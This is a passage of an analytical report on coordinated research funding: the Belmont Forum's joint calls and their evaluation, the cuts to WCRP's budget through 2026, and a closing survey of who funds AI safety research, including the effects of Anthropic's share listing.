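These calls made 136 awards worth €154 million. The awards went to 28 per cent of full applications, but this rate depends heavily on when a call turns applicants away. In the 2012 call on coasts, seven of nine full applications succeeded, compared with 22 of 135 in the 2017 call on biodiversity. Yet teams that registered for the biodiversity call had a slightly better chance of an award, at 15 per cent against 11 per cent for the coastal call. The biodiversity call also had 113 teams write full applications that failed, compared with two in the coastal call. A strict first stage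 saves applicants a lot of work when each application needs partners in three countries.

The awards equal about 74 per cent of the €207 million committed to the same calls. The invented call spent only 71 per cent of its pledges because its funders ran out of money at different points, and this may explain part of the real shortfall too. But the two columns may not measure exactly the same thing. The committed sums seem to include some help in kind, and two calls awarded more than their listed commitment, though for the coasts call this may be because someone swapped the figures for the two 2012 calls. The figures for the 2019 calls were also incomplete in 2020, and without those calls the share rises to 78 per cent. Small differences in counting would not easily explain why the food call awarded only €5.7 million of the €20.1 million committed.

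### Who chose the themes

The funders chose most of the themes, and they started early. According to the agenda of IGFA's *International Group of Funding Agencies for Global Change Research 2010 Meeting* (2010), participants in Cape Town heard about eight possible themes, six of them presented by funders' representatives, including Killeen on water security. WCRP's director, Ghassem Asrar, presented climate services, which supply climate information to decision-makers, and Thomas Rosswall presented food security, with papers from an international agricultural research programme. IGFA's members could then indicate which themes interested them.

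WCRP and the other programmes had ninety minutes to explain how they could help achieve the Belmont Challenge. This reversed the relationship of the 1990s, when the programmes brought their own plans to IGFA and asked for money.

The first three calls covered water, coasts and food. Scientists still had some influence, because ICSU and its social science counterpart sat on the Forum at the time and researchers attended the scoping workshops. But WCRP's scientific committee had no right to propose a call, and the merger did not change that.

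In 2014 Future Earth, the new international programme that was absorbing IGBP, IHDP and DIVERSITAS, tried to bring the two sides closer. It had collected about 500 research questions and reduced them to 62 priorities, which it hoped would match some of the Forum's calls. The programmes also suggested that the Forum's projects pay Future Earth a 5 per cent administrative fee, but some members thought their organisations would find this difficult to handle. In discussing how to work together, the Forum's side insisted that it would always keep its own criteria. Members asked for a more developed proposal the following year.

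The funders' choice of themes left relatively little for WCRP's field. The call closest to that field, on how predictable the climate is and how the climates of different regions affect each other, awarded €13.1 million to eight projects, the third-largest total of any call but only 8.5 per cent of the €154 million. The calls on the Arctic, mountains and coasts probably supported some physical climate research, so the field's share was probably higher. The €13.1 million was more than WCRP's income from 2015 to 2020, but WCRP did not control how it was spent.

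### The calls up to 2026

Between 2020 and 2024 the Forum added six calls to its list of commitments, totaling €64 million, on subjects including soils, migration and health. The largest was a second call on climate, environment and health, at €15.1 million. The 2024 annual report gives a total of more than €302 million committed to 192 projects since 2012. The individual calls it lists add up to €271 million, perhaps because the list leaves out the newest ones. The lower totals in the Forum's *History* appear to be older.

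In 2024 the Forum launched calls on cities, tropical forests and climate vulnerability in Africa. South Africa's National Research Foundation led the African call, and the Forum announced the winners in 2025. Teams could apply to the African and forest calls in English, French, Portuguese or Spanish. The 2012 memorandum had required English, which favoured teams that already worked in it.

The Resilience call, led by French and Taiwanese agencies, opened on 18 June 2025. A second call on oceans had a deadline of 30 April 2026. The Belmont Forum announced that four Brazilian agencies had joined the oceans call after its launch, opening it to researchers across Brazil. Under coordinated funding, one agency's late decision can determine whether a whole country's researchers can compete.

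Joint calls are slow. The Belmont Forum was already scoping its Resilience call in June 2024, a year before the call opened, and gave October 2026 as the earliest start date for projects. In November 2025 members approved a third call on the Arctic and a third on biodiversity, with scoping to follow in 2026. If these take as long as Resilience, their first projects will begin in 2028 or later.

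## Judging whether joint calls changed anything

By 2020 the Belmont Forum's calls had funded 136 projects, but some of the researchers might have found money and partners without the calls. To judge additionality (the research or collaboration that happened only because of a call), an evaluator needs evidence of what researchers and funders would have done without one.

For its tenth anniversary, the Forum commissioned an evaluation from Technopolis Group, a consultancy, and Science-Metrix, a firm that analyses scientific publications. Vermeer and colleagues carried it out between September 2019 and August 2020. They called the Forum's scientific impact "impressive" and found that the Forum also had a significant effect on policy.

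### What the evaluators had to work with

The evaluators used five main sources:

- 40 interviews, of which 29 were with the Forum's secretariat, members or partners, five with outside organisations and six with funded researchers
- a survey of about 1,600 funded researchers, with 138 usable responses (8.6 per cent)
- a survey of the Forum's 35 members and partners, with 18 usable responses (51 per cent)
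- two case studies, on collaboration between richer and poorer countries and on overlap with other programmes
- 371 papers from projects in the 2012 to 2014 calls, of which 157 were old enough for a reliable count of citations

The appendices also give a response rate of about 16 per cent for the researchers' survey, which seems to count all 237 responses, including 87 that were too incomplete to use and 12 from people who had not received funding. The survey ran from March to May 2020, as the pandemic began, and clashed with the Forum's annual reporting. Few people from the early calls replied, and 101 of the 138 remaining respondents worked in the Global North.

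The Forum was closely involved in the evaluation. Its secretariat sent out the surveys, the evaluators consulted it about which responses to remove, and members of its steering committee discussed the preliminary findings at a workshop. None of this is unusual for a commissioned evaluation. A more serious problem is that the evaluators could not compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones, because the Forum keeps data on the latter confidential.

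The evaluators instead compared papers from the Forum projects with four other groups of papers. The first was the funded researchers' papers from 2007 to 2011, before the calls. The second was papers the same researchers published with other money alongside their Forum projects. The third came from the 2008 call of BiodivERsA, a European network that runs similar joint calls on biodiversity. The fourth was papers on similar subjects supported by large funders, including the European Research Council (ERC), which is known for its focus on scientific excellence.

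### Were the winners stronger from the start?

The table shows some of the results. The first row shows a paper's citations divided by the average for its field, so a score of 2 means twice the average.

| Measure | Forum papers | Same researchers, other papers | Same researchers, earlier papers | BiodivERsA | ERC | All papers on these subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations relative to field | 2.70 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
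| Among the 10% most cited | 40.1% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 29.9% | 36.5% | 15.2% |
| Among the 1% most cited | 6.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| Authors in two or more countries | 73% | 59% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| Authors from both North and South | 44% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 29% | 17% |
| Among the 10% most interdisciplinary | 25.7% | 15.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 14.2% |

Forum papers scored 1.37 points above the average for all papers on these subjects, but the same researchers' earlier papers had already scored 0.93 points above it. About two-thirds of the lead therefore existed before the grants, which suggests that the panels picked strong teams.

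The remaining third could be an effect of the funding. Vermeer and colleagues thought the Forum had helped researchers build the capacity for influential work. If so, the researchers' other papers should also have improved, but they did slightly worse than the earlier ones. More likely, something about the projects themselves attracted citations, such as their subjects or their international teams. Researchers may also have credited the Forum mainly in their best papers.

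The evaluators were only partly right that the Forum achieved results similar to the ERC's. A larger share of the Forum's papers ranked in the top 10 per cent, but the ERC did better on average citations and in the top 1 per cent, where the Forum had only ten papers. The evaluators also used an index that depends less on a few very successful papers, which they considered a better guide to average performance in so small a sample. The Forum scored 26.4 on this index, the ERC 33.3 and BiodivERsA 27.5, so a typical Forum paper did about as well as one from BiodivERsA, a similar European joint call.

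A clear lead in citations would not show that a call had met its aims, because a paper can be widely cited without answering any of the call's questions. An in-depth review of the projects was outside the evaluation's scope. The evaluators did look for shared data, which is closer to the purpose of coordination. They could confirm that seven of 75 projects from the 2012 to 2016 calls had put data sets online. The real number may be higher, because project reports were incomplete and some websites had closed. Many of the projects also began before the Forum adopted its open data policy in 2015.

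### Did people work with different partners?

The share of papers with authors in more than one country rose from 50 per cent before the calls to 73 per cent in the Forum's projects. Over the same period it rose to 59 per cent in the researchers' other papers, perhaps because science was becoming more international. Subtracting that nine-point rise from the 23-point rise in the Forum's projects leaves 14 points that the Forum might explain. For papers with authors from both North and South, the same calculation leaves eight points out of 17.

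These estimates could be too low if researchers also wrote other papers with people they had met through the Forum, or too high if they moved international work they would have done anyway into their Forum projects. Part of the increase also came from the calls' three-country rule. A better test is whether the partners kept working together after the money ran out. In the survey, 72 per cent of respondents thought this likely or very likely, but many of the projects were still running.

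The figures on North and South also depend on who belongs to the Forum. The evaluators defined the South as countries eligible for development aid, including large research nations such as China, Brazil and India. All three had agencies in the Forum, while BiodivERsA's members were European. Researchers from the South took part in more international papers, but they were lead or corresponding authors on 31 per cent of Forum papers, about the same share as before the calls.

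The clearest change is that Forum papers were more interdisciplinary. About a quarter of them were among the 10 per cent most interdisciplinary papers, compared with fewer than one in six of the same researchers' earlier or other papers. General trends or the choice of researchers cannot easily explain this gap, because the same researchers' other work hardly changed. The calls asked for teams from several disciplines, and the projects seem to have produced a different kind of research.

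The evidence on partners outside research is weaker. Non-governmental organisations had authors on 8.7 per cent of Forum papers, twice the share in the researchers' other papers. But companies had authors on a smaller share of Forum papers, so the total share with an author from outside research was almost the same, at 15.4 per cent for Forum papers and 15.1 per cent for the others.

### What a citation in a policy document shows

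To study the effect on policy, the evaluators searched Overton, a database of more than two million documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks. Of the papers from the 2012 to 2014 calls, 31.8 per cent were cited in at least one of these documents. The share for all Forum papers was lower, at 22.2 per cent, mainly because the newer papers had had less time to be cited.

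In three environmental fields, the share was 34.2 per cent for the Forum, 33.1 per cent for the ERC, 20.6 per cent for NERC and 18.6 per cent for the NSF. Vermeer and colleagues suggested that collaborative calls might help research reach policymakers, but the ERC did almost as well without running such calls, which counts against this. The choice of subject may matter more. The Forum's members picked themes such as fresh water and food security partly because governments needed answers, so officials would probably have read research on them whoever had funded it.

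Most of the citations came from reviews of the science or from advisory papers, so the evaluators treated them as a first step towards policy and not as evidence that any policy had changed. For evidence of policy change, they relied mainly on the projects' own reports. Of 65 projects from the 2013 to 2016 calls, 18 reported some policy outcome, a category that included workshops and advice.

One team reported that its work on the Blue Nile had contributed to Ethiopia's 2017 decision to protect Choke Mountain. It also said the decision followed many years of effort by others, so the project may have helped to complete the case without being essential to it. In Jordan, researchers worked closely with the water ministry to build a model of the country's water system, and the team's German members trained local engineers and scientists. The team had strong indications that the ministry would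 keep using the model, which is better evidence of influence than a citation. The evaluators noted that such effects can take ten or even twenty years to appear in full.

### Would the projects have happened anyway?

Of the 131 researchers who answered the survey question, 67 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that their collaboration would have started without the Forum's money, and 13 per cent thought it likely or very likely.

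Their answers to a related question were less favourable. When the evaluators asked whether they would have worked with the same or similar partners without the Forum, only 50 per cent thought it unlikely, and 46 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely. The figures for finding research money elsewhere were almost the same. Many respondents apparently believed that their particular team depended on the Forum but that they could have done something similar without it.

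Even these answers are weak evidence. The 67 per cent is about 88 people, or one in eighteen of those invited. They had all won money and might want to apply again, so they had a reason to stress how much they needed it. Honest respondents may also find it hard to imagine what they would have done otherwise. The evaluators found that quite a few funded researchers did not realise their money came through the Forum, since they had dealt mainly with the office running their call.

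The teams that lost could provide better evidence. In the 15 calls with figures, 358 full applications failed. The calls probably made a real difference if most of those teams broke up, but added less than the winners believe if many carried out their projects anyway. The comparison would still favour the winners, because the panels ranked them higher.

Coordinated funding happens to create a fairer comparison group, made up of teams that lost only because one funder ran out of money, like P3 in the invented call. These teams are about as good as the winners, so later differences between the two groups are more likely to come from the funding. An evaluator would have to account for the losing teams tending to come from particular countries.

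### Did the agencies change anything else?

The amount committed to a call does not show how much the call added to research funding on the subject, because contributions need not be new money. The members' survey included a question on whether the Forum had brought in more national investment, but the published results leave out the answers.

The members had launched new calls worth more than €20 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of what IGFA's members reported spending on global change research in 1995. To align research more widely, the Forum would have to influence how its members spend the rest of their money. Members told the evaluators that the Forum helped them learn from agencies in other countries, coordinate their activities and win support for new ideas at home. These effects could be important, but the evaluators did not compare national programmes from before and after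 the members joined.

Four of the 18 organisations in the members' survey thought the joint calls overlapped to a large extent with other programmes. The evaluators could not tell whether this meant that the calls duplicated existing work or deliberately built on it.

### What the calls cost

The evaluators put the cost of the Forum's secretariat at 4 to 5 per cent of the budget for the calls, including staff and software that the NSF provided for free. In Technopolis's experience, management takes 7 to 10 per cent of the budget of a simple national programme and often 12 to 15 per cent of a complex one. The evaluators concluded that the secretariat seemed efficient, but they thought it was badly understaffed.

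Their figure leaves out what the members spent on choosing projects and managing the grants, as well as much of the work of preparing the calls. The evaluators asked for these costs, but the members could not provide them. A rough estimate is possible for an average call, which received 33 full applications and awarded €10.3 million. Suppose that:

- three reviewers spend a day each on every application
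- a panel of 20 people meets and prepares for four days
- six agencies each assign a tenth of a post for three years
- the office running the call employs one person for two years

This adds up to about 4.6 years of work. At €100,000 a year, it would cost €460,000, or 4.5 per cent of the awards. Adding the secretariat would bring management costs to about 9 per cent, which is still reasonable for an international programme but no longer unusually cheap.

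The flat membership fee makes small contributions expensive. Members that paid the fee in cash paid €20,000 a year, while the smallest contribution to a call was about €60,000. A member that contributed only that amount would spend more on fees over four years than on research.

Applicants also spend time that no budget includes. In the ten calls with complete figures, 912 teams registered, 372 submitted full applications and 106 won. If each registration took a team ten working days, much of it spent finding partners abroad, and each full application took another 60 days across all the partners, the teams would have spent about 31,400 days, or nearly 300 for each award. At €400 a day, their time would be worth €12.6 million, almost 10 per cent of the €132 million awarded. Teams that won nothing would account for three-quarters of that time.

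These are assumptions, and halving the days would halve the cost. Some of the time was useful, since an unsuccessful team can submit its idea elsewhere. But applicants may well have spent more on the calls than the secretariat did. In the survey, 55 per cent of the funded researchers thought the effort was largely in proportion to the chance of success, though the unsuccessful teams might have answered differently.

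### How the Forum responded

Vermeer and colleagues recommended that the Forum continue its work, agree on its objectives, enlarge the secretariat, find the money for this, adopt clearer annual plans and do more to publicise results. None of these six recommendations involved following up unsuccessful applicants or measuring what the calls had added.

The Belmont Forum shared the evaluation with its members in October 2020 and published it with the appendices. In its announcement, the Forum promised an official response with plans for all six recommendations. It also said that its projects had "strongly contributed to informed decision making", which is a stronger claim than the evaluators' evidence on policy supports.

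Some later steps match the recommendations. According to the Belmont Forum's annual report, raising membership contributions had strong support in 2024, and the Forum approved money for new staff. The Forum also proposed a committee to review its membership structure.

The Forum now also publishes stories about individual projects, much as the evaluators had suggested. One describes a project at a sugar mill in Nicaragua, where many workers had chronic kidney disease. Researchers tested a programme of rest, shade, drinking water and hygiene, and reported less decline in kidney function, better productivity and a positive financial return. The result is valuable, but it does not show whether the research needed a joint call. American, Swedish and British funders paid for the project, and any one of them might have supported a similar study.

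### Later figures

The Forum has kept growing since the evaluation, with current totals of €302 million and 192 projects, but these figures don't measure what it has added. The Belmont Forum's *Our Work* page puts the average project at €1 million, although the totals work out to almost €1.6 million per project. The gap may again come partly from the difference between committed and awarded money.

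The Belmont Forum also counts more than 2,500 publications that were cited in policy documents "and/or" appeared in prestigious journals, so the total doesn't show how many had any use in policy. It is also unclear how many people were involved, because the Forum's annual report mentions more than 1,000 scientists and other participants in one passage and more than 3,300 in another. The two figures perhaps cover different roles.

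### What to record from the first call

A funder group can avoid most of these problems if it collects the right information before it announces any winners. It should record:

- whether the partners have worked together before, and what each team plans to do if it does not win
- every team's score and the reason it failed, with separate entries for weak proposals and for good ones that a funder could not afford
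- each applicant's consent to a later follow-up by an outside evaluator, so that confidentiality does not rule out a comparison
- how much of each funder's contribution is new money, and what the rest would otherwise have paid for
- the days that applicants, reviewers and agency staff spend on the call
- whether each project shares what it promised, and on time
- any changes that funders make to their own programmes because of the call

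The evaluator should ask winning and losing teams the same questions, perhaps three years after the decision and again after eight. The most useful questions are about things others can check, such as whether the project went ahead, who paid for it and whether the partners have published together since.

The questions also need to stay the same from one call to the next, because a single call involves too few teams to show much. An average Forum call had nine winners and 24 unsuccessful full applications. If 60 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the others were still working with their partners after three years, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The same gap across all 15 calls, with 136 winners and 358 unsuccessful applications, would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

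## Keeping coordination going when a contributor withdraws

Funders that join voluntarily can leave, or stay and pay less each year. Payments from WCRP's sponsors shrank over two decades, and then the United States ended a grant that would have supplied nearly half of the programme's expected income for 2026. The Belmont Forum also depends on the US, which has paid for some of the Forum's staff and is leaving the institute that hosts its secretariat.

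### How the sponsors' payments fell

The IOC once promised US$250,000 a year, but by 2020 it was paying about CHF 23,000, and WCRP expected the same amount for 2026. Stammer and Cleugh put the IOC's support in 2021 at around 20 per cent of its level up to the early 2000s, and the WMO's at about 30 per cent.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with other figures. CHF 23,000 is only about a tenth of US$250,000, but by 2005 the IOC was already paying less than it had promised, so Stammer and Cleugh may have compared CHF 23,000 with what the IOC actually paid. The WMO's total contribution for 2020, including salaries, was CHF 1.25 million, which is 64 per cent of the average of just under CHF 2 million a year expected for 2004 and 2005. The 30 per cent probably covers something narrower, such as money for scientific activities. Excluding salaries, the WMO's contribution has continued to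 fall. It was CHF 449,000 in 2021, and WCRP's forecasts for 2026 were CHF 320,000 at best and CHF 208,000 at worst.

Stammer and Cleugh give no reason for the long decline. For the IOC, part of the explanation is that the United States earmarked a grant the IOC had used to pay its share. The causes of the latest cuts are clearer. When the JSC met in Paris in May 2025, it asked the sponsors about their finances. According to WCRP (2025), Karen Evans of the IOC said that a key donor country was reviewing the UN agencies and that UNESCO had cut its budget by 30 per cent as a precaution. Véronique Bouchet of the WMO said her organization had made similar cuts.

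Cuts of this kind can severely affect outside partners because salaries are difficult to reduce quickly. The IOC had a revised budget of US$18.4 million for 2026 and 2027 but planned to spend only US$16.3 million. It left staff costs at US$12.4 million, so it had to cut all other spending by 36 per cent, from US$6.0 million to US$3.8 million.

The WMO's main problem was unpaid dues. WMO (2026) reported that members owed CHF 44.3 million at the end of 2025, CHF 15.2 million more than a year earlier, and CHF 73.2 million by 30 June 2026, more than a full year's dues. At that point the WMO had enough cash for just over two months, plus a working capital fund that could cover another month and a half. It delayed hiring and cut travel, and Switzerland waived two years of repayments on the headquarters building. In June, one member that owed a large share of the total announced that it would soon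 pay part of what it owed.

None of this appears in the WMO's approved budget, which fell only from CHF 139.3 million for 2024 and 2025 to CHF 138.7 million for the next two years. A programme that relies on a larger organisation therefore needs to track the cash its host collects as well as the budget its host approves.

### Planning for the worst case

WCRP prepared its 2026 budget in May 2025, several months before it would know how much the WMO and the United States would pay. In the best case, it forecast income of CHF 950,000, including CHF 457,000 (48 per cent) from the United States. In the worst case, income would be CHF 381,000. Four-fifths of the difference came from losing the US grant, and the rest from the WMO paying CHF 112,000 less.

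The finance committee planned for the worst case. It first set aside CHF 74,000 for overheads, which left no room for an in-person JSC meeting, interns, or training and new equipment for the secretariat, and almost none for staff travel. It then added CHF 163,000 from the reserve to the remaining CHF 307,000 of income, giving it CHF 470,000, enough to meet 38 per cent of the CHF 1,240,500 requested. The table also includes CHF 20,000 that the WMO was expected to give to a modelling group in one of the core projects.

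| Part of WCRP | Requested, CHF | Allocated, CHF | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six core projects | 645,000 | 275,000 | 43% |
| Six Lighthouse Activities | 350,500 | 100,000 | 29% |
| Training academy and its support office | 135,000 | 70,000 | 52% |
| JSC's joint priorities | 110,000 | 45,000 | 41% |
| Total | 1,240,500 | 490,000 | 40% |

The committee started with CHF 40,000 for each core project and CHF 15,000 for each Lighthouse Activity. It then added small amounts for work it wanted to protect, such as the large assemblies that projects hold every four years, a new group's first meeting and some training. Its joint priorities included an assessment of climate tipping points. Unlike cutting every request by the same percentage, starting from equal sums gave no advantage to groups that had asked for more than they needed. It also saved time, but it took little account of real differences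 in need.

Every group received some money, which some scientists at the Paris meeting thought was a mistake. Jan Polcher, co-chair of GEWEX, pointed out that the number of budget lines had doubled in six to eight years and suggested concentrating the money. Fanny Adloff, who runs one of the project offices, replied that even small sums could help people from underrepresented regions take part. Closing all six Lighthouse Activities would have added about CHF 17,000 to each core project's CHF 40,000. But it would also have ended the programme's newest work, including work by groups that had brought in more scientists from poorer countries.

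The JSC approved the budget and decided to create a contingency fund of CHF 100,000 for communications, essential travel and fundraising. The draft budget already had a strategic fund of the same size, and it is unclear whether the new fund replaced it or was additional.

WCRP expected its reserve to be CHF 700,000 at the end of 2025, but only because its groups had agreed to cut that year's plans. Without those cuts, it would have been CHF 511,000. The draft also gives about CHF 700,000 for the end of 2026, although taking out CHF 163,000 should leave about CHF 537,000.

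### What happened in 2026

The committee was right to be cautious. By the time the JSC met online in April 2026, the US grant had gone and the WMO had reduced its contribution. The committee left the 2026 budget unchanged, but the secretariat warned that the reserve could not support the 2027 budget to the same extent.

During the meetings, WCRP found that its reserve was about CHF 260,000 larger than the cautious estimate it had presented. It also expected new income from New Zealand. The JSC therefore revised the 2027 budget to give more to the core activities, some of whose members had complained that the committee's own share was too high.

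The CHF 260,000 is more than half of what WCRP had hoped to get from the United States. If the money was already there in May 2025, some of the cuts may have been unnecessary, though part of it may have come from groups later spending less than planned. In Paris, the secretariat could not give an accurate spending figure because the WMO's new finance system was not yet fully working, and managers who don't have an accurate balance for a fund may cut too much or too little.

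The cuts mainly affected meetings and staff. CLIVAR reported that limited funding was affecting its staffing. Both CLIVAR and GEWEX found virtual meetings less effective. WCRP had agreed to pay for the academy's support office through 2026 but said it could not keep paying unless its finances improved. One Lighthouse Activity, Safe Landing Climates, was open to closing in 2027 if it found no new work. Another, My Climate Risk, had only recently added some of its regional groups, and its members were disappointed that it might close.

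Work paid for by other funders continued. Modelling centres began the first simulations for the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, with large contributions from national funders. The regional modelling project CORDEX set up a new office with the European Space Agency and the University of Cape Town. The effects of less planning may take longer to appear, since groups that cannot meet in 2026 may produce weaker plans for research several years later.

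### The US position

The United States withdrew only part of its support for WCRP. The lost grant was listed under the US Global Change Research Program, with the NSF's name beside it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*, that programme has no central budget, and the government funds its member agencies directly. NASA's support for the GEWEX office was separate, and in April 2026 GEWEX expected NASA and the European Space Agency to pay for the office jointly. WCRP therefore had some protection because its US support came through two separate channels.

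On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on leaving organisations he considered contrary to US interests (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). It lists the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (IAI) but not the WMO. The United States still has to pay dues as a WMO member, whereas its grant to WCRP was voluntary.

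The IAI is an intergovernmental body with 19 parties in the Americas, including the United States, and has hosted the Belmont Forum since 2018, according to the IAI's *Who we are*. The Forum keeps its host despite the US withdrawal, but the withdrawal may leave the IAI with less money and fewer staff to help the secretariat.

The NSF belongs to the Forum as an agency, so it can remain a member after the US government leaves the IAI, even if it contributes to no calls. It is unclear whether the NSF will join the calls now in preparation. If no US agency does, American researchers will have to cover their own costs, but the Forum could still run the calls, since agencies from other countries have led recent ones.

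### A secretariat on borrowed staff

The Forum's central office is easier to disrupt than its calls. In 2020 it had one director, two US-funded fellows, and part-time staff lent by members. The 2020 evaluation recommended five to six posts, costing about €800,000 a year.

When an agency lends a fellow to the secretariat, the accounts show no income from that agency, so its support is easy to overlook. But if the fellow left, the secretariat would have to fund a replacement's whole salary. Listing all borrowed staff, software and office space at replacement cost would make this risk clearer.

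The Forum's decision in 2024 to pay for new staff should make the secretariat less dependent on loans, but fees would have to rise to cover the cost. If all 30 members in 2020 had paid the €20,000 fee in cash, they would have raised €600,000, but the recommended staff would have cost €800,000. To cover that, each member would have had to pay about €26,700.

### Comparing the safeguards

A reserve gives a programme more time to adjust if the programme cuts spending quickly. Under the 2026 plan, WCRP would spend CHF 163,000 more than it received, and a reserve of CHF 700,000 could cover a gap of that size every year for just over four years. If WCRP had kept spending CHF 950,000 a year on an income of CHF 381,000, the reserve would have run out in about 15 months.

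Limiting each donor's share of income would keep a fund from depending too much on any one of them, but a strict limit works poorly with so few contributors. If WCRP had allowed neither the WMO nor the United States to supply more than a third of its income for 2026, it could have accepted only CHF 519,000 of its best-case CHF 950,000, and so lost much of the income the limit was meant to protect.

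A fund could instead limit how much of a large grant it spends on regular costs. Suppose WCRP received CHF 457,000 from the United States each year, spent half on the core projects' annual work and saved the rest. After two years, it would have saved enough to replace the grant for a year. It would have done less in the meantime, and the donor would have to accept that some of its money sat unspent. A donor that disliked this could pay for one-off work, such as a conference or an assessment, which leaves the fund with no permanent cost.

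Multi-year pledges help if they cover the right donors. The trust fund requires two years' notice from a sponsor that leaves, but none of its three sponsors left in 2025 or 2026. The WMO stayed but paid less, and the United States, an outside donor, owed no notice. A rolling pledge, in which a donor promises three years of payments and adds another year each January, would be safer because the fund would still have two years of money to come if the donor decided not to add a year. Many public agencies could make such a pledge only subject to their annual budgets, but an agency could provide certainty by paying the full amount at the start, if its rules allow.

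Scaled fees, in which larger members pay more, are fairer to small funders but increase the damage when a large one leaves. If the Forum's members shared the €800,000 cost of the secretariat equally, losing one member would cut income by about 3 per cent. If one large agency paid a quarter, its departure would cut income by €200,000, more than the cost of one post. A few broad fee bands could reduce both problems. For example, ten small members could pay €12,000 each, fourteen medium-sized ones €28,000 and six large ones €48,000. This would also raise €800,000, with no member paying more than 6 per cent.

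Members do not always pay compulsory fees. The WMO's members must pay their dues on 1 January, but at the end of 2025 they still owed 26 per cent of that year's total. The WMO suspends a member's voting rights only after more than two years of arrears, and 37 members had lost theirs by mid-2026. A large member can therefore cause a cash crisis well before it loses its vote. A small fund could respond sooner, for instance by ending a member's say over new spending after six months without payment.

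Having hosts in several countries protects WCRP as a whole better than it protects each project. A US funding cut does not close an office that Germany or Norway pays for. But each office still depends on its own funder, and WCRP's chair, Tim Naish, told the Paris meeting that offices sometimes lose their funding at short notice. A project is better protected when two funders support its office, as GEWEX planned, provided each can cover the essential staff for a while if the other withdraws.

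Foundations and companies could replace some of the lost public money, but probably not quickly. In Paris, Daniel Kull, who runs the WMO's development partnerships, said that major foundations could offer substantial funding if there was already a relationship of trust. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Wellcome Trust were already among the funders of the WMO's 59 active projects, worth about CHF 135 million in all. Donors were also still willing to fund work they had chosen, and the WMO's voluntary contributions rose from CHF 29 million in 2024 to about CHF 40 million in 2025, even as unpaid dues grew.

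WCRP made slower progress. It decided in May 2025 to create a fundraising committee but had not yet formed it in April 2026. By then it expected money from New Zealand and had begun talks with the Wellcome Trust. It was also preparing a pitch to the finance sector for its two main modelling projects. Financial firms already use climate data to calculate risk, but because much of the data is public, each firm has a reason to let others pay.

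The WMO's checks on donors also slow the search for new ones. WCRP's groups are not allowed to engage with a company or foundation until it has passed a review of the risk to the WMO's reputation, even if the money would go through another institution. Many participants at the April meeting found the procedure too onerous, and the secretariat agreed to look for a simpler one for small sums. Some participants also worried about donors gaining undue influence, which is a reason to have checks. In September 2026 WCRP was still inviting governments, companies and foundations to discuss support. A programme that starts looking for new donors only after losing an old one should expect to rely on its reserve for a year or more.

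## Which of these arrangements suit AI safety funders

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent them from causing serious harm. Much of the money for it comes from private donors, who can usually pay researchers in any country and so avoid the main obstacle to joint climate funding. But AI safety funding has other problems: one couple provides about half of the money, AI companies help pay for research on their own products, and new AI models appear faster than funders can choose projects through a two-year call.

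### Who pays in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient committed US$168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and US$351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Field-building includes training researchers and helping new organisations start. In September 2026 Coefficient was on track to commit more than US$1 billion that year, including US$352 million committed in August.

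The table shows some of the other funders. The OpenAI Foundation's figure comes from *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Zaremba, who heads the foundation's AI resilience team. The Alignment Project's figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The rest come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grant platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November.

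| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Over US$130 million in grants, not yet final in June 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over US$75 million in 2025 | All its giving, including other causes; it mainly advises donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$34 million in 2025; US$63 million in its main 2026 round | Mostly AI |
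| Astralis Foundation | Over US$60 million by August 2026 | Money from more than a dozen donors |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Research on making AI systems act as people intend |
| Schmidt Sciences | US$10 million in 2025 | Academic research on AI safety |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | Individuals and new organisations |

Manifund's estimates for thirteen funders add up to about US$566 million for 2025 and US$1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72 to 54 per cent. However, the totals count some money twice, and the 2026 total includes a guess of US$250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Moskovitz also gives through other channels, including US$29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

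Governments and companies often attach narrower conditions. AI Forge, a programme run by two US agencies, offers about US$1.5 million per project, but only to American universities. Nvidia has promised UK researchers five years of computing, which it values at US$250 million. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to US$50,000 in credits for its own product, Tinker (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

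### What Anthropic's listing has changed so far

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing created many potential donors, but little new money for AI safety had become visible by the end of the month. As Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains, the money could come from three places:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about US$74 billion on 23 November. It has no timetable for giving the money away.
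- About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches their donated shares, in some cases three for one. Most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth US$112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not binding, and restrictions on some of the shares may last until November 2027.

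The fund and the staff programme were together worth about US$144 billion at the price on 23 November. If 1 per cent of that reached AI safety, it would equal more than three-quarters of Manifund's total for 2026. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers as its main example of what the fund might support, and says the company does its safety research internally, so outside safety researchers cannot count on the fund.

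Money can also take a long time to reach them after donors are free to give it. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, stressed how hard it is to put philanthropic money to use. Staff may put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

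### How the existing joint arrangements work

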